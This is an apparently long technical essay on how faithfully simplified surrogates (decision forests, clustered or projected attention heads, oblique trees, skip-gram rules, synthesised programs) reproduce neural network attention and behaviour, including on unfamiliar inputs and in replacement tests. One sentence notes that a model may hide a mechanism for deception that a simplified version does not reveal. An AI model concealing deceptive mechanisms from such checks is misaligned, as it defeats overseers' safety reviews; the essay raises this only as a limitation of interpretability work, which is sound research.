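The difference was much larger on the long recordings, which contained up to 15 utterances each. Chorowski and colleagues forced each network to produce the correct phonemes and checked whether at least 90% of the attention fell within 20 frames of the correct one. The content-based network could align sequences of up to about 120 phonemes when the same utterance was repeated, and 150 when the utterances were different. The location-aware network could align up to 200, and they suspected that noise from the many irrelevant frames caused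 its failures.

They therefore restricted attention to a window of frames around the middle of the previous row. With this change, the location-aware network could align nearly all the long recordings. When it had to recognise the phonemes itself, its error rate was about 20% on recordings made from up to 11 utterances. The content-based network still failed, even with a narrow window.

A network with direct access to only one earlier row could handle recordings about ten times the usual length. It needed a tighter limit on how far attention could move from one step to the next, which is nearly the opposite of strengthening attention over longer intervals. A wider window worked better than a narrow one, though, probably because it was closer to the training conditions.

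These recordings mainly test whether a network can keep track of its position in the audio. The utterances in them were unrelated, so distant information could not have improved the transcript. Wang and colleagues could still be right that hybrid attention would struggle with a task that required such information, but their influence scores don't provide evidence for it.

### Fitting the same trees to a content-based network

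As a control, one could train a content-based network alongside the hybrid one and fit the same forests to both, which would help with several of these problems. The two formulas differ only in the term U f(i, j), so the comparison would indicate how much of the forests' accuracy depends on that term.

Work by Chorowski and colleagues gives some reason to expect similar results. They drew the attention matrices of their content-based network and two location-aware networks for the same utterance, and found them "very similar visually". The content-based network attended from left to right and did not confuse two occurrences of the same sounds. It seems to have learned to track its approximate position in the recording, presumably using the decoder's state.

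The outcome is uncertain, however. In the 2014 model, attention without the gate and the penalty for moving backwards mixed up repeated sounds. Visual similarity may also be misleading, because the median threshold puts many cells from the faint tail of a row in the "high" class, and two matrices that look the same can rank those cells differently. The filters might well affect the ranking, since they respond to previous attention near a frame but not to attention more than 100 frames away.

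The comparison would need both forests to use the same recordings, instead of the 770 that each network recognised best, and both networks to produce the correct transcripts so that their rows match. Training several networks of each kind would show how much the accuracy varies by chance.

If the forests did equally well on both kinds of network, their accuracy could not be evidence of a direct link between rows. If they did clearly better on the hybrid networks, the difference would be only a rough estimate of how much the link adds to predictability, because a network trained without the link may learn to compensate by using its decoder state differently.

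### What can still be said for the study's reading

Wang and colleagues left out the encoder and decoder states, which are specific to one network, because they hoped that the way attention affects itself would follow rules that hold across different models. A description of how attention usually moves can be useful without explaining why it moves that way.

Parts of the trees' account agree with the equations. Only the last row directly affects the new row, and it had the highest influence scores. Older rows also affect the new row through the decoder's state, which is consistent with the claim that past attention influences present attention over several steps.

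The long recordings provide better evidence of that influence than the trees do, because Chorowski and colleagues changed the network instead of only observing it. Adding the previous row to the formula made a large difference to what the network could align and recognise. This supports the view that attention depends on its own past as well as on the encoder and decoder states, but not the stronger claim that it depends on its past instead of them.

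For some purposes, it doesn't matter why successive rows of attention resemble each other. By predicting which tokens Llama-3.1-8B would need next, AttentionPredictor made it generate text 1.4 times as fast as a standard system that also moved stored tokens in and out of fast memory. A forest that predicted a speech recogniser's focus could similarly be used to choose which frames to skip, whether the resemblance came from the filters, the decoder's state or the order of the sounds.

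## Simplified attention on unfamiliar inputs

A forest that chose which frames to skip would have to handle whatever people recorded, but Wang and colleagues tested theirs only on well-recognised TIMIT files. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) fitted simplified accounts of attention to small transformers on familiar inputs, then compared them with the original networks on inputs that differed in known ways.

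Their experiments don't use decision trees, but the lesson probably carries over because the procedure is much the same. In both cases, researchers record a network on familiar inputs, replace continuous values with something coarser, and take agreement with the network as a sign that the coarse version describes it. One of their methods sorts vectors into a small number of groups, much as the speech study sorted weights into levels.

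### Matching brackets

The main task uses an artificial language with 20 types of bracket, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type. The transformer reads a sequence from left to right and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

Suppose the sequence so far is `( [ ] { ( )`. The nesting depth at each position is the number of opening brackets up to that point minus the number of closing ones.

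| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The current depth is 2, and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is the `{` at position 4, so the only closing bracket that fits is `}`. The `[` at position 2 has the same depth, but it is already closed.

The transformer has two layers with one attention head each. After training, it seems to work roughly as follows: the first layer attends broadly to the whole sequence and computes the depth, and the second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second layer.

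The 200,000 training sentences contain brackets nested at most ten levels deep. Each test set has 20,000 sentences. Some have familiar structures, meaning that the same pattern of opening and closing brackets occurs in the training data with other bracket types. Others have new structures, and others are nested more than ten levels deep. The test covers only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets. The networks were perfect or nearly perfect on familiar and new structures, and about 75% accurate on the deeper sentences.

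### Three simplifications

The second layer compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues recorded these vectors, each with 32 numbers, on 1,000 training sentences and simplified them in two ways.

Clustering groups similar keys and similar queries, then replaces each vector with the centre of its group. With 16 key groups and 16 query groups, most query groups corresponded roughly to a depth, and the nearest key group usually had the same depth. A person could therefore read the head as a list of cases, such as "at depth 3, attend to brackets at depth 3".

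Projection finds the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most, using a method called singular value decomposition, and discards the rest.

A different simplification leaves the vectors alone and gives all the attention to the top-scoring position. It requires no data for fitting.

Friedman and colleagues then ran the whole network with the simplified head in place and counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

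| Simplification | Familiar structures | New structures | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Close match | Worse match | Worse match |
| Projection onto four dimensions | Nearly 100% of predictions match | Considerable disagreement | Considerable disagreement |
| Top position only | Close match | Close match | Some disagreement, slightly more accurate than the network |

Someone who tested the four-dimensional version only on familiar structures would conclude that four numbers explain the head. They would then expect the network to fail on new structures, but it handles them almost perfectly. Someone who relied on top-position attention would slightly overestimate how well the network does at greater depth.

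### How unfamiliar were the new structures?

The sentences with familiar structures are also short. None has more than 30 brackets, because long structures almost never recur. Even 15 pairs of brackets have about 9.7 million balanced arrangements, ignoring the depth limit. Short sentences are presumably easier, so Friedman and colleagues separately tested new structures of up to 32 brackets. The gap appeared there too, so length alone does not explain it.

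Another check, in an appendix, seems more worrying. They drew fresh sentences from the same distribution as the training data and rejected only exact duplicates. Nearly all of these sentences had new structures, and the results were almost identical to those for the long sentences with new structures. So the simplifications failed even on the kind of sentence that the network normally handles, and the high agreement on familiar structures may partly reflect how easy that set was.

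### What the simplified versions lose

The bracket that the second layer should attend to is always an even number of positions back, so the keys and queries prominently encode whether a depth is odd or even. Clustering and projection preserve this feature but blur finer differences. When they made the network attend to the wrong position in short sentences with new structures, that position was usually too early, and it was off by an even number. On the deeper sentences, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded.

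Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features matter for new inputs but account for little of the variation between vectors. Projection drops these features because it ranks directions by variation, regardless of their effect on the output. A decision tree should help keep them because it ranks its tests by how well they predict, but it can still lose rare patterns if its leaves have a minimum size. If each recording supplies one example and every leaf needs at least 64 examples, as in the speech study, a pattern that occurs in only 50 recordings cannot have its own leaf.

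Top-position attention is less faithful to the original network for a different reason, which is that it makes better predictions. At greater depth, the original network often gave its highest weight to the correct bracket but still made the wrong prediction, because too much attention went to other positions. Putting all the attention on the top position corrects such errors.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a result that may explain the stray attention. For a row with L positions,

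largest weight ≤ exp(highest score − lowest score) / L

If the range of attention scores stays bounded, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of positions, L, grows. In the language model Gemma 2B, the range averaged 5.69 across attention heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that range could not give any position in the file a weight above 0.074. Deeper bracket sentences probably have more positions competing for attention, but Friedman and colleagues did not test whether this caused the errors.

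When inputs are unfamiliar, attention can become more concentrated instead of spreading out. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports this in a regression task and adds that flattening the attention did not restore performance.

Chorowski and colleagues had already tried top-position attention in their speech recognisers. On ordinary test recordings, it raised the phoneme error rate from 18.0% to 22.3% for the location-aware network and from 18.7% to 20.2% for the content-based network. Keeping the top ten frames instead left both rates practically unchanged. Top-position attention was faithful on most bracket sentences, but it changed the speech recognisers' output even on familiar recordings, probably because a phoneme lasts for several frames and the network benefits from combining them. On very long recordings, however, sharper attention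 helped the location-aware network, which resembles the result for deeply nested brackets.

### Code in other programming languages

The bracket language is highly artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time onto fewer dimensions, then measured how well the simplified network agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

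Average agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, but there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than the training data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code often gives away the type of bracket, so the network depends less on precise attention.

The averages also hide large differences between heads. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated words (names that had already occurred in the function) to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the unseen languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came after it. Copying a name requires attention to the exact place. The gaps were smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

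A simplification could thus score well on average over all heads and characters but fail at the copying one head performs, just as a speech forest could score well but miss the focus of attention.

Simplifications do not always become less faithful on unfamiliar inputs. In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues describe transformers that translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplifications remained equally faithful when a verb appeared in new combinations, and were only slightly less faithful when sequences were longer than in training.

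### Would wider data close the gap?

The simplifications may have failed because the data used to fit them was too narrow. Friedman and colleagues accept that adding unfamiliar inputs to that data might reduce some gaps. For example, clusters fitted partly to deeper sentences would probably represent those depths better. They did not run this experiment, and they doubt it would always work, because a rare or weakly represented feature could still be lost.

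Wider data also helps only if somebody knows which inputs to add. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this would be hard to guess. It describes 270 small transformers trained to judge whether sequences of a single bracket type were valid. On the training data, checking that the brackets nest properly gave the same answers as checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers on sequences such as `())(`, where the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

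Most of the networks applied one of these two rules to such sequences, but a small group judged them by their first bracket alone. These networks must have used something else on the familiar data, where they were at least 99% accurate and the first-bracket rule would have been right only 75% of the time. A surrogate fitted to their behaviour on that data would therefore not contain the rule they used on the new sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same concern about safety checks, since a model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in a simplified version of it.

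Li and colleagues' main finding is more encouraging. Networks usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar sequences if, on familiar data, one of their attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Attention on familiar inputs can therefore help predict what a network will do on unfamiliar ones, at least for someone who can compare many networks trained on the same task.

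The heads themselves were less dependable. In the most common type, 25% attended to the positions in the unfamiliar sequences that their earlier behaviour implied they would avoid. A tree fitted to such a head's attention on familiar data would predict the opposite of what the head did. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar data but changed substantially on the unfamiliar sequences. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so testing a change to a network on familiar inputs gives little idea of its effect on unfamiliar ones.

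In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about choosing better features. In one of their five tasks, a language model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. They found the internal variables the model uses for such tasks by moving values from one input to another and checking that the answer changed as expected. Their best method then predicted whether the model would answer correctly by testing whether these variables still controlled its output. It improved the area under the ROC curve by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods.

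This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because they predicted which rule a whole network would follow, while Huang and colleagues predicted whether single answers would be right. But it suggests that features with a tested causal role are a safer basis for a surrogate than features that only predict well. The only such support for the earlier attention levels in the speech study is that the exact previous row enters the formula.

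Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and that they simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying several together might produce larger gaps. Larger networks remain mostly untested, although *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a related effect in versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The versions differed only in how many attention heads used a sigmoid function, which made little difference on familiar text but a large, uneven difference on unfamiliar text.

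Testing on other kinds of input is not yet routine. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests network parts identified with one sentence form on other forms. But in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues scored their rules only on text from the training data, even though they found that rare distracting words could suppress the features the rules describe.

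### A matching test for the speech trees

The equivalent test for the speech study would be to fit the forests as before and then score them on failed, noisy and much longer utterances.

The failed utterances are already available among the recordings that Wang and colleagues left out. In the code experiment, simplified heads agreed with the original network less often when the network was wrong, so the forests may well do worse on the failed utterances too.

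Adding background noise to the test recordings in steps is an easy way to make noisy utterances. The words stay the same, so one can see how much noise it takes before the forests stop matching the network. The network would have to produce the correct phonemes at every noise level, as in Chorowski and colleagues' alignment tests, so that each noisy row has a clean counterpart.

Long utterances are harder to handle. One could make them by joining recordings end to end, as Chorowski and colleagues did, but the speech study's features cover only 659 frames, and three recordings of average length are longer than that. The forests would need different features, such as the levels within 50 frames of the previous focus.

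The level boundaries would also need to be recalculated for each recording, because nearly every cell of a recording ten times the usual length might fall below the old median. A study should report the persistence baseline for each set, because failed or noisy attention may be easier or harder to copy from one row to the next.

If agreement between the forest and the network dropped, researchers would still need to find out which one had failed. The forest might predict that attention will keep moving forward when the network's attention has stopped following the speech, or it might predict the wrong position while the network's attention is still following it. Both forests could have the same accuracy, but the first would make the recogniser look more reliable than it is, and the second less. TIMIT's phoneme marks could be used to distinguish the two cases.

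## Putting trees, rules and programs in place of network parts

Even on noisy or very long recordings, an accuracy score only compares a forest's predictions with attention that the network has already computed. A replacement test makes the network use the predictions. The network runs up to the part that the surrogate imitates, the surrogate's output replaces that part's output, and the rest of the network runs on it. The test measures how this changes the network's final behaviour, such as the phonemes it transcribes or the next word it predicts.

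Surrogates with equal fidelity can do different amounts of damage. In the invented row of 100 frames, errors on the ten peak frames would cut off nearly all the sound the decoder needs, while errors on ten faint frames would hardly affect it.

In the bracket and code experiments, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues replaced an attention head with a simplified version and ran the whole network. Other researchers have tried replacing network parts with decision trees and computer programs.

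### Trees for the last layers of an image classifier

The early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into features, which are numbers that depend on patterns in the image, and the last layers turn the features into a class. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) fitted trees to replace the last layers.

An ordinary tree tests one feature at each node. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features:

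go right if w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b ≥ 0, otherwise go left

Here the z's are the features, the w's are learned weights and b is a constant. The tree is sparse if most weights are zero, so each test involves only a few features.

Greedy methods produce poor oblique trees, so Hada and colleagues used an algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization. It starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, then repeatedly improves the nodes, one level at a time. For each example that reaches a node, it finds which branch currently leads to the better prediction, then refits the node's weights to send each example to its better branch. A penalty pushes many weights to zero. If all of a node's weights become zero, the node drops out of the tree.

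The main experiment used VGG16, an image network, on photographs from 16 classes such as goldfish, school bus and Siberian husky. The trees took as input the 8,192 features from VGG16's last convolutional layer.

| Classifier | Test error | Features used | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own last layers | 6.79% | 8,192 | – |
| Sparse oblique tree | 7.90% | 1,366 | 39 |
| Smaller sparse oblique tree | 9.56% | 408 | 31 |
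| Ordinary tree | 21.2% | 619 | 1,381 |

The ordinary tree was inaccurate and far too large to read, which suggests that single-feature tests may be a poor way to imitate a network. The smaller oblique tree has one leaf per class and seems to group the classes by background. Bald eagles, for example, are in the same branch as killer whales and speedboats. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road, but they did not test this.

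They trained the trees on the true classes instead of the network's predictions. This makes little difference here because the network was wrong on only 0.2% of the training images. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used the network's predictions as labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, their best tree had a test error of 11.7% with 1,298 nonzero parameters. The layers it replaced had 59,134 parameters and an error only about one percentage point lower. The best tree grown with CART, a standard greedy method, had an error of 23.4%.

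Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call a tree "approximately functionally equivalent" to the layers it replaces if its predictions are the same or nearly the same on the training and test data. They do not require the tree and the layers to agree on every possible input, because real images occupy only a tiny part of the feature space.

In this setting, replacing part of the network with a tree gives no information beyond a fidelity score. No layers come after the tree, so its prediction is the final output, and counting how often the replacement changes that output is the same as measuring fidelity.

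### Using a tree to control the network

Hada and colleagues used the tree to work out how to change the network's predictions. They then changed the features in the original network with a mask, which sets some features to zero and can add a positive amount to others.

Suppose a node sends an image right if

0.8z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.6z₃ − 0.4z₄ ≥ 0

For an image with features 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the sum is −0.24, so the image goes left. If a mask sets z₃ and z₄ to zero, the sum becomes 0.18 and the image goes right. The same mask works for every image, because this network's features are never negative, only positive weights remain, and the constant b was close to zero in their trees. Adding a little to z₁ and z₂ keeps the sum away from zero when the image has neither feature.

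Combining the masks for all the nodes on the path to a class's leaf sends every image to that class. Blocking the entrance to a leaf is enough to keep images out of its class. A mask can also switch images from one class to another if the two classes' leaves share a parent.

These masks are certain or nearly certain to work in the tree, but not necessarily with the network's own last layers. In the network, the masks that force a single class worked for all 16 classes, on both training and test images. Those that prevent a class or turn one class into another mostly worked. A mask needed to control only about 200 of the 8,192 features. The network's classifications also stayed practically the same when it received only the 1,366 features that the tree used.

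Forcing a class may be easier than it looks because, as Hada and colleagues note, the tree would choose the desired class from the added amounts alone, without the image's own features. Those amounts can also be large. In the plots for one image, average feature values are at most about 0.3 before the mask and above 1 after it. Forcing the class therefore shows that certain features can push the network towards "husky", but not that the network relies on them to recognise a husky in an ordinary photograph.

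The controls make the result more convincing. A sparse linear classifier had a test error of 9.84%, about two percentage points higher than the tree's, but the masks derived from it failed for every class. Masks derived from the ordinary tree also failed. The linear classifier predicted fairly well but didn't show how the network would respond to a change, and its error rate alone would not have revealed this.

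Another control mixed all the features together without losing information. An oblique tree that used every mixed feature could still match the earlier accuracy, but a sparse oblique tree had an error of 11.3%. This suggests that small groups of the network's original features specialise in particular classes.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also traced features back to the image itself. One node of their tree separated bags from sneakers with 32 of the 400 features, which mostly respond to the area where a bag has its top left corner and a shoe has a gap. The network had mistaken an oddly shaped bag for a shoe. When they drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified it correctly. This is only one image, but a useful split condition should allow this sort of prediction.

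### Rules for the output of attention heads

In the image classifiers, the surrogates replace the layers that make the final decision. Attention is further from the output, and what it passes on depends on which positions receive weight and what the network copies from them. Friedman and colleagues tried to describe both with rules in their 2025 study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads.

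The method starts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. A feature might be active on the word "If" or on words for vehicles. One autoencoder supplies the features that enter an attention head, and another supplies those that come out. The aim is to predict when a particular output feature will be active.

Two kinds of score are enough to write down the calculation, and both come directly from the network's weights. The value score of an input feature k measures how much it raises the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly feature q, at the current position, draws attention to a position with feature k. Then

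score(t, i) = sum over q and k of f(q, t) × f(k, i) × attention score(q, k)

output(t) = sum over i and k of weight(t, i) × f(k, i) × value score(k)

where f(k, i) is the activation of feature k at position i. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output feature is active if the final sum is positive.

A skip-gram rule describes a pair of features that raises the output. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" when "If" occurred earlier. "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132 with "then". Both are positive, so the head attends to "If" and the output feature rises.

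An absence rule describes something that stops this from happening. Another feature usually becomes active at "com" in a web address, because "com" draws attention to the "://" before it. The word "twitter" draws even more attention:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Suppose that all three features have an activation of 10 and that no other tokens matter. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://" and the output is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter", the attention scores are 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so "://" gets only 14% of the attention and the output falls to 0.11. Almost all of the drop comes from the lost attention, since the value score of "twitter" is close to zero.

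A counting rule arises when some features raise the output and others lower it. If n tokens each have a value score of 1, m tokens each have a score of −1, and all of them receive equal attention, the output is (n − m)/(n + m). The feature is then active only if the first kind of token is more common. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting, including a feature that responds more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

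The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. To make the search manageable, they kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-position features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating how much each pair affects the output on a small set of texts. The final description is a list of skip-grams, and it predicts that the output feature is active if any of them matches.

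About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules.

"Well" refers to a fairly easy test. For each feature, the positive examples were the 100 texts that activated it most strongly, and the negative examples were 100 random texts in which it was inactive. (An appendix gives 150 of each.) A random stretch of text is unlikely to end at "then", so a rule that checked only for "then" and ignored "If" could score almost as well as the correct one. Telling the two rules apart would require texts that contain "then" without "If", and texts that activate the feature weakly. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that random negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones, so rules that match too much have an advantage.

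Their figures for absence rules also vary. The abstract gives over a fourth of features even in the first layer, and the introduction gives over a third. The results section gives a majority. Absence rules become more common in later layers, so that may be a figure for all the layers. Part of the difference might also come from how the leading skip-gram is defined. The main text takes the highest value score first and then the best matching attention score, whereas the appendix takes the pair with the highest product.

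These figures all count features that have a distracting token, however rarely it occurs. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained the distractor. In the first layer, where this was tested, adding one to four copies of the distractor to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, so the effect is real at least in that layer.

Friedman and colleagues did not put the rules back into GPT-2. A rule predicts whether a feature is active but not how strongly, and later layers need a numerical activation as input. The forests in the speech study have the same limitation because they predict categories such as "high" rather than numerical attention weights.

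### Programs that write attention matrices

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use short Python programs as surrogates. Each program takes a sentence and returns a complete attention matrix, with a weight for every pair of tokens. Hayes and colleagues work with existing models, whereas *Learning Transformer Programs* trains a modified transformer that can then be converted into a program.

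Researchers recorded the attention of every head in four language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For each head, they gave another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest attention weights and asked it to write a program that would reproduce the pattern in new sentences. The programs could use standard tools for grammatical analysis. This second model revised each program once, after seeing the cases where the program had done best and worst. The final library has 1,664 programs, one for every head, and cost about $150.

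To compare a program's matrix with the real one, Hayes and colleagues calculate the overlap:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two weights in each cell, divided by the sum of the larger, with both sums taken over all the cells. Suppose the real weights in a row are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2 + 0) and the larger ones to 1.3 (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1), so the overlap for this row is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

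Both rows sum to 1, so if the program and the head place a share m of their attention in the same cells, the overlap is m/(2 − m). An overlap of 54% means that they agree on 70% of the attention. This measure suits attention better than the share of correct cells, because cells with little attention hardly affect it. In the row of 100 frames, a surrogate that put no weight on the ten peak frames would have an overlap below 3%, however well it matched the other frames.

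The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, which means the programs matched roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention. BERT, which also attends to later words, was harder to imitate. The programs clearly beat three baselines: putting all the attention on a random token in each row, putting all of it on one random column, and spreading it equally.

Those baselines are rather weak. Many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, so the natural baseline is the rule "always attend to the first token", much as it is "copy the previous row" for speech.

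The averages are also less certain than they appear, because an appendix to the same work gives different figures for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%) without explaining why. The appendix describes the matches for Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with those for GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's average of 79%.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to imitate because each head has a narrower role. Another possible reason is that the averages use the best program from a model's whole library, even if it was made for a different head. GPT-2's library has 144 programs, one per head, while the two Llama models have around 700 each. A larger library makes a good match more likely, even if the heads are no simpler.

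This selection has a large effect. For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), and for all but one of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. The programs written for each head had average overlaps of only 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. A program can still describe a head well if it was written for another, but the process looks more like trying out a few hundred generic patterns than working out what each head does.

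### Running a language model on programs

For the replacement test, Hayes and colleagues put the programs' matrices into the running models. The matrix sets where a head attends, while the head's own learned weights still determine what it copies from there. They replaced heads in order of overlap, from highest to lowest.

The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among. Replacing 25% of the heads raised it by as little as 16% on average. At that rate, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 11.6, which is noticeably worse but far from unusable. Across individual heads, higher overlap usually went with a smaller increase, so the fidelity score helps predict how much a program will harm the model.

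They compared this with two other ways of changing the same heads:

| Change to the heads | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Best-matching program | As little as 16% higher with 25% of heads replaced |
| Deletion | Higher than with programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested; about the same as with programs in TinyLlama until roughly 25% of heads |
| Program from a different category | More than 1,000% higher within the first 5–10% of heads |

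Programs from the wrong category perform worse than no program at all, presumably because they cause an attention head to copy irrelevant information that later layers then use. Outperforming them shows that the choice of program matters, but they are a weak baseline.

The more important comparison is with deleting heads. A head that attends almost entirely to the first token is often an "attention sink", which attends there when it has nothing useful to add. A trivial program can match such a head very closely, so the head is replaced early. Replacing it does little harm, but removing it does little harm too. Hayes and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the TinyLlama results, and think that the programs' advantage comes from heads replaced later.

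The problem is more serious in their second test, which used six sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as science and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30–40% of the heads did not clearly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that programs can almost completely capture the role of that many heads. But deleting heads gave nearly the same results as replacing them until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For these models, the test mainly shows that many heads are not needed to answer the questions. Each set had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

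A useful way to report such results would be the share of the damage that a surrogate prevents:

share recovered = (damage from deletion − damage from replacement) / damage from deletion

If deleting a head raises perplexity by 50% and replacing it with a program raises perplexity by 10%, the program recovers 80% of the head's contribution. If the increases are 1% and 0.8%, the program recovers only 20%, even though the replacement raises perplexity by much less than in the first case. One could also start with the heads whose deletion raises perplexity the most, and include the rule "always attend to the first token" as a third comparison.

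### What passing the test shows

A surrogate that passes a demanding replacement test has preserved what the rest of the network needs from the original part, at least on the inputs tested. A fidelity score alone cannot show this, because a person chooses which differences count, whereas in a replacement test the later layers determine that.

The result still depends on how one measures behaviour. A surrogate may keep the same most likely word but change all the underlying probabilities. Passing a test on children's stories also gives little assurance about legal documents, since the simplified bracket heads passed on familiar structures but failed on new ones.

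Passing the replacement test also does not show that the surrogate works the way the original does. A head in GPT-2 computes its attention from queries and keys, while a program might run a grammatical parser and look for the verb. If both attend to the same words, replacing one with the other won't reveal this difference. Several different programs could pass the test for the same head, just as several trees can have the same fidelity.

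Failure does not always mean that the description is wrong, either. Small errors in many heads can add up, and the later layers were not trained to handle them. As Hayes and colleagues argue, replacement lets them test a program without settling the dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's output, but a program that passes still only describes where a head attends.

### A replacement test for the speech trees

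Wang and colleagues' forests have not been through such a test. The speech recogniser in their study would suit it well, because the network gets all its information about the sound through a single attention mechanism. A good result could not be dismissed on the grounds that the network would work almost as well without that mechanism.

The forests would first have to produce weights instead of labels. One could train them to predict all ten levels, which Silas allows, and then give each cell the average training weight of its predicted level. Dividing each weight by its row's total would make the weights in the row sum to 1. Padded cells would get a weight of zero.

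The invented five-frame recording shows how much this loses. Its twenty weights average 0.585 for level 10, 0.22 for level 7, 0.16 for level 6, 0.055 for level 3 and 0.035 for level 2. The table shows the third row rebuilt first from its correct levels and then from its correct "high" and "low" labels.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 100% |
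| From ten levels | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 96% |
| From "high" and "low" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60% |

Two labels do much worse in a long row. In the row of 100 frames, giving all 50 "high" frames the same weight would reduce the peak's share of the attention from 95% to 19%, and the overlap would be about 14%. A forest that predicts every label correctly could therefore still make the recogniser fail.

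Even ten levels may be too coarse, because the rebuilt row would spread its attention evenly over the 30 or so frames in level 10. It might be better for each level to hold a tenth of the total attention instead of a tenth of the cells, which would put most of the levels inside the peak.

Running the recogniser on rows rebuilt from the correct levels, before using the forests' predictions, separates the two sources of error. Any rise in the phoneme error rate at that stage comes from the levels alone, and any further rise comes from the forests' mistakes.

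One can also choose which earlier rows the forests receive. In the milder version, one replaces a single row at a time with the forests' prediction from the network's real earlier rows, and checks whether the next phoneme changes. In the stricter version, the network supplies only the first few rows, and the forests predict each later row from the rows they have already produced.

The strict version would directly test Wang and colleagues' claim that attention depends largely on its own earlier levels and not on the encoder and decoder. The forests receive no audio, so they could not adjust when a speaker slows down or pauses. They would have to guess how far to move the attention forward, and their errors would probably accumulate until the attention was on the wrong part of the recording. If the recogniser still transcribed well, the claim would have much stronger support than it has now.

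The simplest comparisons would be copying the previous row, moving the previous row forward by nine or ten frames, and giving every frame equal weight. Equal weighting is the nearest equivalent to deletion. Attending to only the top frame worsened the results of Chorowski and colleagues' location-aware network by about four percentage points, which gives a rough scale for the damage. A forest that did more harm than that would be a poor substitute for the attention mechanism, however accurate it was.

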